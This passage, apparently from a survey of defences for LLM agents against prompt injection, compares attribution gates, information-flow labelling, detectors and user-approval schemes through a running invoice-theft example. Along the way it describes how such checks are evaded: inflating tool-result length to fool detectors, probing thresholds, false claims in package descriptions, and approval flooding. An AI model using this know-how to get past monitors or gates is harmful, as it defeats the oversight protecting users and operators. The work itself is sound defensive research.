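The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases on Llama but only 14 on Gemma. The researchers wrote the unauthorised actions themselves rather than eliciting them with attacks, so these rates do not predict how many live attacks a gate would catch. They do show that a high score can simply mean that the agent looked something up.

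Agents often have to look up the values they need. In 29 privileged decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks, the user's request outweighed the outside text 75% of the time when the user had supplied the necessary value, but 17% of the time when the agent had to find it.

AttriGuard does not compare scores, but it also performed poorly on the matched cases. In 240 runs of each kind, it blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically allows a call that reappears exactly in its rerun. This happened with 57.5% of the unauthorised calls and 29.2% of the authorised ones.

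### A recipe, a to-do list and a changed argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe on a web page. With the full input, the agent orders chickpeas with probability 0.80. Without the page the probability is 0.001, and without the request it is 0.05. The page scores log(0.80/0.001) = 6.7 and the request scores log(0.80/0.05) = 2.8, so CausalArmor would flag the page even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

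Kim and colleagues assume that, when nobody is attacking, the request is the main support for a privileged action. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Standing, Not Truth* that this assumption fails whenever an agent has to choose from a catalogue. The request names none of the options, so the catalogue outweighs it in every decision, with or without an attack. CausalArmor's cleaning model should keep the ingredients, so the order might still go through. But if someone adds an expensive and unnecessary item to the recipe, it will score much the same as the chickpeas and look just as much like an ingredient.

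He and colleagues try to build permission into their definition. They call a tool call intent-supported if the user's task justifies it, given what the agent has done so far, and observation-driven if it requires influence from outside text "beyond what is warranted by" the task. Under this definition, the chickpeas are acceptable because the user's request warrants the page's influence. However, AttriGuard cannot measure what a request warrants. Most of its test measures one form of influence, namely whether the agent still makes the call after a model rewrites the commands in the outside text. When the call's arguments differ, AttriGuard relies on a judge.

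He and colleagues exclude from the definition cases in which the user authorises outside content, such as a to-do list the attacker can edit, to fully determine the action or argument the attacker wants. They also exclude attacks that change only the text the agent writes, without any tool call. Together, the exclusions removed four of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

The defence still covers cases where the user delegates only part of a decision. An example from He and colleagues is a user who wants an email sent to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page may decide between Alice and Bob, but an attacker who wants the email to go to Carol needs influence that the user never granted. The same reasoning applies to the invoice example. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the invoice lists, the defence does not cover a thief who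 alters the invoice, but it does cover one who sends a separate email.

The exclusion is reasonable for a method that looks for injected control, but it leaves out the requests that are easiest to attack. If a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, an attacker who can add to the list does not need to write anything that resembles an injection. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. With no defence, a static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action itself to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two categories with more specific requests. Attacks adapted to the text filter PIGuard succeeded in 54.2% of the open cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones.

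Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that restrict the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% in every category. For many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools. That blocks the attacker's item on the to-do list, but it would also block any user item that required changing something.

An attack that alters only an argument can work without any instruction. Louck and colleagues studied coding agents that choose between two software packages. The attacker owns one package and uses its description to make a false claim about the other, for instance that it is no longer maintained. In the main experiment, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%.

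The user asked for a package, the catalogue is the proper place to find one, and the agent would choose the same package after AttriGuard turned commands into reports. Louck and colleagues argue that a gate should instead check what they call standing. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to declare that a competitor's package is dead. A program can check this by comparing the subject of the claim with the publisher's registered identity, without knowing whether the claim is true. The check, used as a gate, stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. It does not catch false claims publishers make about their own packages.

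A payment gate could apply the same rule, since only the contractor is entitled to give its account number. The gate would need a reliable way to identify the sender, and it would still fail if the thief had taken over the contractor's mailbox.

### Helpful instructions from strangers

Some outside instructions are legitimate. A checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and an agent that refuses cannot finish the purchase. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. Each of its 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life contains at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent must read to finish. The tasks also require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, which only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do.

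These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL plans in advance, so it could not complete tasks whose next step depended on what the agent found. Li and colleagues told the agents to work without asking for confirmation, because they otherwise stopped too often. A deployment that allows questions might lose less utility than the table shows.

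None of the defences in this benchmark bases its decisions on attribution, so the results do not show how CausalArmor or AttriGuard would perform. Both would face a similar difficulty. A legitimate instruction to log in influences the login, and AttriGuard's rewriting would weaken that instruction along with any injection. The login would still go through if the agent could work out from the request and the facts on the page that it had to log in, but a less obvious step might not.

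Li and colleagues note that a sentence may deserve trust in the official part of a page but not in a user review. A person would use that context to judge whether to follow it. But leaving the judgement to a model gives attackers another target. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that whether an action is appropriate depends on what the user delegated, and that an attacker can mislead the agent about what that was.

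### Opponents who choose the cases

When researchers use attributions to explain a model, they can reasonably judge the attributions by their average accuracy. An average is less useful for a gate, because attackers choose which cases it receives. Suppose a gate always catches 99 of 100 kinds of attack and always misses the other one. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, its detection rate is 99%, but an attacker who finds the kind it misses will get past the gate every time.

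Real detectors can be this uneven. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three text detectors that assign each input a probability of being an attack. He set each detector's threshold on one collection of prompts and kept it fixed while changing the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless, so the misses were not borderline.

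Biswas also shows that a common summary measure can hide this. Calibration error is the gap between a detector's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. On one type of attack, a detector's calibration error was only 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses can add at most m/N to the overall error. Attacks therefore affect the average less as they become rarer, even though each one does just as much damage.

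A threshold also means that an attacker only needs to get a malicious email's score onto the permitted side, even if the email still looks suspicious in other ways. This is easy when the score depends on something the attacker controls directly. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that examine records of an agent's tool calls. One detector relied heavily on the length of the tool results, and lengthening the results that contained injections cut the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 3%. The paper did not test whether the injections would still have hijacked an agent after this change.

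Each decision to allow or block an action also gives the attacker information. One such answer carries at most one bit, but ten could in principle distinguish 1,024 possible thresholds. An operator can keep the reason for a block secret, but anyone who receives a payment knows it was allowed.

*AutoDojo* shows its simulated attacker only how often an injection succeeded. After a few rounds of feedback, attack success against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Feedback does not defeat every gate. When He and colleagues gave attackers much more information about AttriGuard, few succeeded.

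### False alarms on purpose

An attacker who only wants to delay a contractor's payments can try to cause false alarms by getting the agent to read text that makes a legitimate payment look like an attack.

*Influence Is Not Authority* provides some evidence that this could work. The researchers tested AgentWatcher, a defence that finds the text that most influenced an action and has a language model check it against rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged four of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 of each kind, so the conflicting text was enough to get actions blocked that the user still wanted.

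A user's task can still succeed after a flag at the gate. When the researchers also ran complete tasks, AttriGuard reduced authorised work more when the outside text agreed with the request than when it conflicted, the opposite of what they expected. Under conflict, AttriGuard also cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%, so a gate can reduce harm even if its decisions do not closely match what is permitted.

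In *AgentDyn*, however, attacks did make a defence block useful work. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the entire tool result, including any information the agent needs, which is why the agent's utility fell so far under attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent would therefore have had more success with the defence in place than without it.

### One hundred attacks in a million actions

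False alarms are a problem even when nobody causes them deliberately, because attacks are rare. Suppose agents at a large company take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are attacks. A gate catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless actions. It raises

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms
- 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 527 is real. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 12 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the gate could flag no more than about one harmless action in 10,500.

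The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If a fraction π of actions are attacks, then

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

AUROC does not depend on π, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in published evaluations of agent detectors, and they recalculated the results for lower rates. When 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. At 0.1%, it raised about 250 for each true one, a precision of 0.4%.

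Their best result on AgentDojo at a 2% attack rate came from a released monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, for a precision of 32%. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, as in the example above, the same rates would produce about 430 false alarms for each true one.

The mix of harmless cases affects precision too. At the 2% rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 11.7% when all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a text detector that did almost perfectly on its standard test but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. No threshold on any of the three detectors they trained gave both good overall accuracy and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. At a payment gate, the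 harmless actions that resemble attacks are payments to new accounts, where a delay is also most likely to annoy someone.

Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by checking only privileged actions. If a tenth of the million actions are privileged and all the attacks are among them, a 5% false-positive rate gives 4,995 false alarms instead of 49,995. Even then, 98% of the alarms would be false.

A gate with low precision can still be worth using. If each attack would steal $88,000, as in the fraudulent invoices described earlier, stopping the 95 detected attacks would save about $8.4 million. Calling the payee before each of the 50,090 flagged payments, at $10 a call, would cost about $500,000. The calls would save far more than they cost, provided that someone made them and acted on the answers.

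### Asking the user

Many gates instead ask the user to approve flagged actions. At a 5% false-positive rate, they ask about tens of thousands of harmless actions to catch 95 attacks, and users learn that the answer is nearly always yes. In a study of 16 people described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

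*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behaviour in 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An operator should therefore not treat a history of approvals as evidence that an action is safe.

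In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people rejected a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If users rejected fraudulent payments at that rate, they would stop 13 of the 95 detected attacks and approve the other 82. The real rate could be much higher, since the testers were reviewing commands and not their own payments. It could also be lower, because users have little reason to object to a prompt that shows a plausible name and an unfamiliar account number.

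Attackers can add to the fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker flooding users with approval requests. The attack always succeeded without a limit on requests, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with limits. The users' behaviour was assumed, not measured, but the results make deliberate false alarms more worrying, since an attacker could use harmless alarms to prepare the user for a harmful one.

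The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that it cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can affect. A payment to an outside account cannot happen inside a sandbox, so it would still need a prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. A gate could use influence scores to decide when to prompt, but many of those prompts would be about payments whose details the agent had properly looked up.

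### The comparison with spam filters

One could object that spam filters have all these faults and are still useful, so a gate on an agent's actions shouldn't be held to a higher standard. Spammers choose their wording, test it against the filters and get some of it through, yet few people would want an inbox without a filter.

The economics of spam explain much of the difference. An attacker who spends c on each attempt, succeeds with probability p and gains G from each success makes an average profit of

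pG − c

A spammer earns very little from each message, so even a filter that lets some spam through can make the business unprofitable. Recipients can delete the spam that gets through and check the spam folder for legitimate messages. No single mistake matters much, so the average error rate is a sensible measure of the filter.

If a successful attack gains $88,000, a success rate of one in 10,000 still yields an average of $8.80 per attempt, far more than it costs to send an email. If a gate stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In practice, attempts are not independent, which often favours the attacker, who can reuse an injection that has worked once.

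Making attacks harder is enough when each success gains the attacker little, the victim can undo the damage, and the operator has time to notice a series of attacks. These conditions hold when an attack makes an agent file messages in the wrong folder or draft a bad reply. Attribution scores could be a useful filter in such cases, even though they don't measure whether an action is permitted. They could also serve as one of several layers of defense for more serious actions, since they would leave fewer attacks for the other layers to handle.

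Attribution scores are not enough protection on their own when an agent could make a large transfer, publish a secret or delete the only copy of a file. *AutoDojo* points out that agents act through tools whose effects are often irreversible, so a single hijacked step can do real harm. For these actions, the worst case matters more than the average, and a low score alone should not permit them.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a check that relies on a signed grant instead of measuring influence. The user or operator signs a message listing the effects the agent may cause, and a separate program compares each tool call with that list. Text from outside can affect the call's arguments but cannot forge the signature, and the paper proves that such text therefore cannot make the program permit an effect outside the granted set. If the grant covers payments of up to $5,000 to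 three listed accounts, no email can add a fourth account or raise the limit. An email could still make the agent pay the wrong one of the three, or pay nobody. And if the grant lets the agent pay any account it finds in the inbox, an attacker can get an account into the set by emailing its details.

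## What happens when the attribution is wrong

The fourth premise of the argument for gating is that the gate causes no harm when the score is wrong. A score can miss a span that influenced the action, or report an influence that a span did not have. The cost of each error depends on what the gate does with the score. In the invoice example, the thief's email might escape notice, or the score might point to a harmless email:

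| What the gate does | The score misses the thief's email | The score wrongly points to a harmless email |
|---|---|---|
| Logs the score | The money goes out, and an investigator looks in the wrong place | An investigator suspects the wrong sender |
| Cleans up high-scoring spans | The thief's text stays, and the money goes out | The cleaning model may remove facts the agent needs |
| Blocks the action | The money goes out | A payment that was due fails |
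| Asks the user | The user sees no prompt, and the money goes out | The user sees a needless prompt |
| Masks low-scoring spans | The agent never sees the thief's email and cannot act on it | The email stays visible, and the action faces a stricter check |

If the attribution method misses the influence of the thief's email, the gate lets the theft through unless it masks spans. With masking, the same error hides the email from the agent before the agent chooses an action.

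AGENTARMOR, whose policy check relies on a judge's list of dependencies, lacks this protection because the agent has already read everything. Wang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded only 3% of the time on AgentDojo and that utility fell by about 1%. But a theft can still get through if the judge misses a dependency.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

RTBAS combines attribution with information-flow control, a software security technique used since the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from the data inherits the label's restrictions. In RTBAS, a label has an integrity part (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality part (public or private). One label is stricter than another if it is less trusted, more private, or both.

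When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, which is the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. For example:

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

In ordinary software, the code shows which data went into a result, but in a language model, any part of the input might have influenced the output. The safe rule is therefore to give the output the combined labels of everything the model read. Once an agent reads one untrusted email, this rule marks all its later actions as untrusted. This problem is called label creep, and RTBAS uses attribution to limit it.

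### RTBAS step by step

Developers supply the labels, and developers and users together set a policy, which gives the strictest label that each tool call may have without confirmation. At each step, RTBAS does the following:

1. A screener, which is either a judge or an attention classifier, picks the spans that the next step needs.
2. RTBAS joins the labels of those spans. Call the result L.
3. It masks every span whose label is not at or below L, leaving a placeholder.
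4. The agent chooses its tool calls from the remaining text.
5. RTBAS compares L with the policy for each call. If the policy permits L, the call runs. Otherwise the user has to confirm it.
6. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and L.

RTBAS repeats the screening before the agent replies to the user, and labels the reply in the same way.

In the invoice example, suppose that the user's request is trusted, the emails and the web page are untrusted, and the policy allows "send money" without confirmation only if L is trusted. Ignoring confidentiality, the possible outcomes are:

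| Spans the screener picks | L | What the agent sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Trusted | Request only | The agent has no account number and cannot pay properly |
| Request and contractor's email | Untrusted | Everything | The agent may propose either account, and the user must confirm |
| Request and thief's email | Untrusted | Everything | The agent may propose either account, and the user must confirm |

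Picking the contractor's email instead of the thief's makes no difference here, because both are untrusted and picking either one leaves both visible. The screener only determines whether the agent sees any untrusted text. If it does, only the user can prevent a payment to the thief.

More detailed labels would help. Zhong and colleagues note that an integrity label could instead list the sources that influenced the data. The join would then be the union of the lists. If the screener picked the request and the contractor's email, L would be {user, contractor}, and RTBAS would mask the thief's email because its source is not in L. If the screener picked the thief's email instead, the agent might propose the theft, but L would include the thief's address. The policy could reject that source, or the prompt could show it to the user. Someone would still have to decide which addresses may supply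 account numbers.

### Why a wrong choice of spans need not break the policy

Zhong and colleagues write that mistakes by the screener "cannot compromise security". Their argument does not depend on how accurate the screener is. Whatever L turns out to be,

action = model(spans with labels at or below L)

and the action runs without confirmation only if the policy permits L. Every span the agent could see when it chose the action was therefore one that the policy permits to influence it. This would be true even if the screener picked spans by tossing a coin.

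If the screener wrongly omits a span that is stricter than L, RTBAS masks it, and the agent may fail because it lacks information. If the screener wrongly includes a strict span, L becomes stricter, and the user may get an unnecessary prompt. Masking and the policy check provide the protection, while attribution affects how much useful work the agent can do. The attention classifier's 81% accuracy would be alarming in a gate that blocks on the score alone, but here errors mostly disrupt the user's tasks.

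This claim is slightly too strong. The screener reads all the spans, including those that RTBAS later masks, so a masked span can influence which other spans stay visible. Suppose each label lists its sources, and a contractor sends an invoice from one address and a correction from another. A thief's email might cause the screener to treat the correction as irrelevant. RTBAS would then mask both the correction and the thief's email, and the agent would pay the wrong amount from the original invoice. L would not list the thief as a source. An attacker can still do much less this way than by writing to the agent directly.

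### What the guarantee still requires

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that RTBAS's guarantee is only as good as its labels and policy. In one AgentDojo case, text labelled as trusted contained an injection, and RTBAS did not track it. RTBAS also treats unlabelled text as public and trusted, so an operator who connects a new tool and forgets to label its output removes the protection without warning. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted would prompt the user more often but would be safer when a label is missing.

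Masking must be complete, so that the agent cannot recover a masked span from anywhere else. The attention classifier computes its scores from a draft that the agent writes using the unmasked history. RTBAS has to discard that draft, because an injection may have influenced it. The published algorithm computes a masked history for the agent's reply to the user, but then passes the unmasked history to the model. This is probably a misprint, since the function is defined to take masked messages, but a developer who copied it literally would break the guarantee for replies.

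Everything the agent and its tools produce needs a label. In the rent example from Kim and colleagues, the agent repeated an injected claim in its own reasoning. If that reasoning counted as trusted, masking the landlord's notice would not remove the claim. Tools can lose labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. The agent could send private data to the user and read it back with a public label.

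In the invoice example, RTBAS prompts the user for confirmation under the same conditions whether the payment goes to the contractor or the thief. Its guarantee allows the theft if the user confirms it. The protection therefore depends on the user reading the prompts, and people often approve prompts out of habit.

### Results for attacks and data leaks

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. Utility under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention classifier. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the judge and by 7.4% with the classifier.

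The test involved no users. RTBAS skipped every call that would have needed confirmation, so the results show how well the policy and masking work when every confirmation request is denied. The agent would be more useful with an attentive user and less secure with an inattentive one.

The loss of utility varied by environment. Agents with RTBAS completed about 5% more travel and office tasks on average than undefended agents. In the Slack environment, utility fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention classifier. Many Slack tasks involve reading an outside website and acting on it, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without confirmation.

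The 37 tasks with private data, on which Zhong and colleagues compared the two screeners, covered payments, flights and shopping. The table shows the share completed when the user refuses every request for confirmation and when the user approves every one:

| Method | User refuses everything | User approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| RTBAS with the judge | 40% | 83% |
| RTBAS with the attention classifier | 43% | 75% |
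| Mask all private data, never ask | 35% | 35% |

A system that asked users for confirmation before every call completed no tasks in its worst case, when users refused. RTBAS completed all but one of the 15 tasks that a human expert could complete without confirmation.

By design, a confirmation that RTBAS missed in these tasks usually means that the agent went ahead without data it needed, not that it leaked data. The method that masks all private data failed to ask for confirmation in 51% of tasks, although its agent never saw anything private to leak. In flight-booking tasks, it failed to ask 58.3% of the time, often because a booking needs a card number, and the judge reduced this to 8.3%.

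Running the screener roughly doubled the cost of a banking task, from 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with the attention classifier and 3.2 cents with the judge.

### Deleting everything above a label

The idea of making the model answer again from permitted text appeared earlier, in work by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Their system uses deletion attribution, but it deletes spans by label instead of one at a time. It first produces an answer from all the documents. For each milder label, it then removes every document above that label and checks whether the original answer is still likely:

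perplexity(answer | permitted documents) − perplexity(answer | all documents) ≤ λ

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the mean is 0.9 with all the documents, which gives a perplexity of 1.11. If the mean falls to 0.8 without the untrusted documents, the perplexity rises to 1.25. The difference of 0.14 is less than λ, so the system may use the trusted label. If the mean falls to 0.5 instead, the perplexity rises to 2.00, and the answer keeps its untrusted label because the difference of 0.89 is greater than λ.

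When a milder label passes, the system runs the model again on the permitted documents and returns the new answer, rather than attaching the label to the original answer. Even if the test was wrong, the new answer cannot contain anything from the removed documents.

Grouping by label also handles the repeated injections that defeat one-at-a-time deletion. If copies of the thief's instructions arrive in an email and on a web page, both are untrusted, so the system removes them together. If the user's own payment records, which are trusted, list the contractor's account, the transfer may remain likely without any email, and the agent can make it under a trusted label. A transfer to a new account number that appears only in an email would not get that label, whether the account belonged to the contractor or the thief.

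Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 models from 2023, which are now very old. On questions about news articles, a milder label was possible in 647 of 3,465 cases, and the smaller model's system found it in 57% of them. But 23% of the labels it made milder left out a source that the answer needed, so a gate that relied on these attributions would have been wrong in those cases. The system stayed within the label each time because it discarded the original answer and wrote a new one, though the new answer could be worse.

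In 20 agent conversations where a milder label was possible, the system found such a label 17 times with the smaller model and 19 times with the larger. Asking the models which documents had mattered found one 9 times with the smaller model and 16 times with the larger. On a harder test with 14 documents and about 16,000 possible combinations, deletion found exactly the right sets for 86% of questions, compared with 2% and 13% for asking the models.

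An attacker can still make the system less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that adding distracting, untrusted text can prevent the system from finding a milder label. The search can also take a lot of computation. With only two levels of trust, it needs one check and one rerun. When many labels cannot be ranked against each other, though, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six levels, and they designed RTBAS's screener to need only one call.

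### FIDES: hiding data without attribution

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which treats everything the model reads as something that could influence what it writes, rather than estimating influence. FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.

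If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. The answer goes into another variable. An operator can also limit the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options, and let the agent read it. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction but can still cause harm if the question is whether to pay.

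To pay the invoice, the agent could plan the whole task without reading an email: search the inbox, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and send the money. The emails could not make it call an extra tool, but the quarantined model might extract the thief's account number. A policy that requires trusted arguments would require approval for the payment, while one that checks only the decision to call the tool would let the theft through. Costa and colleagues say their AgentDojo policies do not check tool arguments, although some restrict who may receive private data.

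In tests of FIDES on several agents, the same attack succeeded 152 times against an undefended GPT-4o agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks. The FIDES count of zero excludes three cases that the benchmark had counted as successes, because the policy permitted the action or the attack only changed text. Without the policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the agent could choose to open a variable and read the injection.

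The labels in this test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. An operator does not know in advance where attacks will appear, so the result shows that FIDES enforces labels correctly but doesn't show that an operator's labels would be correct.

The cost in ordinary tasks was substantial. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

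| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policy checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered some of the utility lost to label creep, except in travel, where the policy was lenient and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, utility in travel rose to 68%. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intentional. In these cases, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but after reading it the agent is no longer allowed to make payments.

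FIDES tracks the data that enters an action, but its formal guarantee does not rule out every leak. Someone who can observe the order of tool calls may learn a little about hidden data from the agent's choices. The guarantee also does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

### CaMeL and the price of planning in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts the agent further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts values from outside text, and each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

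In FIDES, the agent can read a hidden email and change its plan, but doing so results in a stricter label. In CaMeL, the agent cannot revise its plan after seeing the emails' contents, so a thief cannot add a second transfer. However, the account number for the planned transfer still comes from an email, and the policy must specify whether that source is acceptable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the implementation's use of Python, because the language's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove where information can flow.

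In the comparison by He and colleagues, CaMeL's benign utility on Gemini-2.5-Flash was 38.04%, compared with 67.39% for AttriGuard. CaMeL also used about 127,000 input tokens per task, while the undefended agent used 12,000. However, CaMeL's utility did not fall under attack, and AttriGuard offers no guarantee.

Planning in advance does not always reduce utility this much. He et al. also tested IPIGuard, which makes a plan before reading outside text but lets the agent use read-only tools while carrying it out. Its benign utility on Gemini was 73.91%, higher than AttriGuard's, but 3.43% of attacks succeeded. Part of CaMeL's loss of utility therefore comes from how strictly it enforces the plan.

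### Counting the user's approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of this kind are unfair to systems that use labels. Researchers usually count a task as failed if the defence blocks a call, but let the undefended agent act without restriction. Many real agents ask the user before every consequential action, so a fairer measure is how many of those requests a defence makes unnecessary.

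They gave four agents the same approval mechanism and ran them on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the average number of approvals needed across all the tasks that each agent completed, and the share of tasks it completed without any:

| Agent | Approvals | Completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels, hides nothing | 32.4 | 35.5% |
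| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES. It gives the agent the policies and labels so that the agent can plan around them, and requires the agent to justify opening a variable. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

The system can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email containing a ten-item to-do list, the user might otherwise have to approve ten calls. With endorsement, the user approves the email once and the agent treats it as trusted. This reduces fatigue but makes a mistake more harmful, because an item that an attacker hid in the list would run without another prompt.

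Kolluri and colleagues assume that users stop every harmful action they are asked about. They leave the design of the prompts to future work, but suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, since attackers cannot change the labels. For the invoice, a prompt that names the email address the account number came from would be more useful than one that shows only the number and the amount.

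### Auditing influence after the event

NeuroTaint uses attribution only after the agent has finished. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe how it reads the complete log of a run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. It distinguishes three kinds of path:

- Content from the source appears in the action, perhaps paraphrased or summarised.
- The source changes which action the agent takes, although none of its content appears in the action.
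- The agent stores the content in memory and uses it later, possibly in another session.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of where each piece of information came from, including information saved between sessions. For each sensitive action, it compares the action's content with the sources by wording and meaning. If it finds no match, it removes or replaces a suspected source and tests whether the agent would still have acted. In one of its test cases, an agent stores a confidential forecast and includes it in a report three days later. A log of the later session alone would not show where the forecast came from.

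On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the paths NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real paths. Its F1 score, which combines both measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. FIDES is designed to prevent forbidden flows by assuming that every visible input matters, so it will flag many paths along which nothing harmful travelled. Its lower score therefore does not show that it is insecure. The scenarios also match the three kinds of path NeuroTaint was built to find.

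Auditing takes about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and does not delay the agent. An error rate of several percent is more tolerable in an audit than in a gate, because missing a path cannot authorise a payment and a person can check a false path. The audit cannot stop the first theft, but if NeuroTaint traces a transfer to the thief's email, the operator can try to recover the money, remove the email from the agent's memory and correct the label or policy that allowed the payment.

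## Defining, guaranteeing and testing robustness

Most research on robust attribution concerns a property called stability, while a gate needs a different property. An attribution method is stable if similar inputs get similar attributions. For every input x′ within a distance ε of x,

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ m

where h is the attribution and m is the largest change allowed. A gate is robust if no attack within the attacker's power both succeeds and passes. If A is the set of all inputs that the attacker can bring about, then

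no x in A makes the agent propose a harmful action that the gate allows

If a gate alters the input and has the agent choose again, robustness depends on the action the agent finally carries out. A gate that blocks everything is robust in this sense, so robustness is useful only if the gate also preserves benign utility.

### Stable scores and robust gates

A method that gives every span a score of 1, whatever the input, is perfectly stable, but a gate built on it treats every action alike, so it either allows all thefts or blocks all payments. Conversely, a gate that blocks anything scoring above 1 stops every theft even if the score of a thief's email jumps between 5 and 500 as the thief changes a few words.

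Stability can even work against a gate. The contractor's email and the thief's email might differ only in the account number. A stable method has to give such similar texts nearly the same score, but the gate has to treat them differently.

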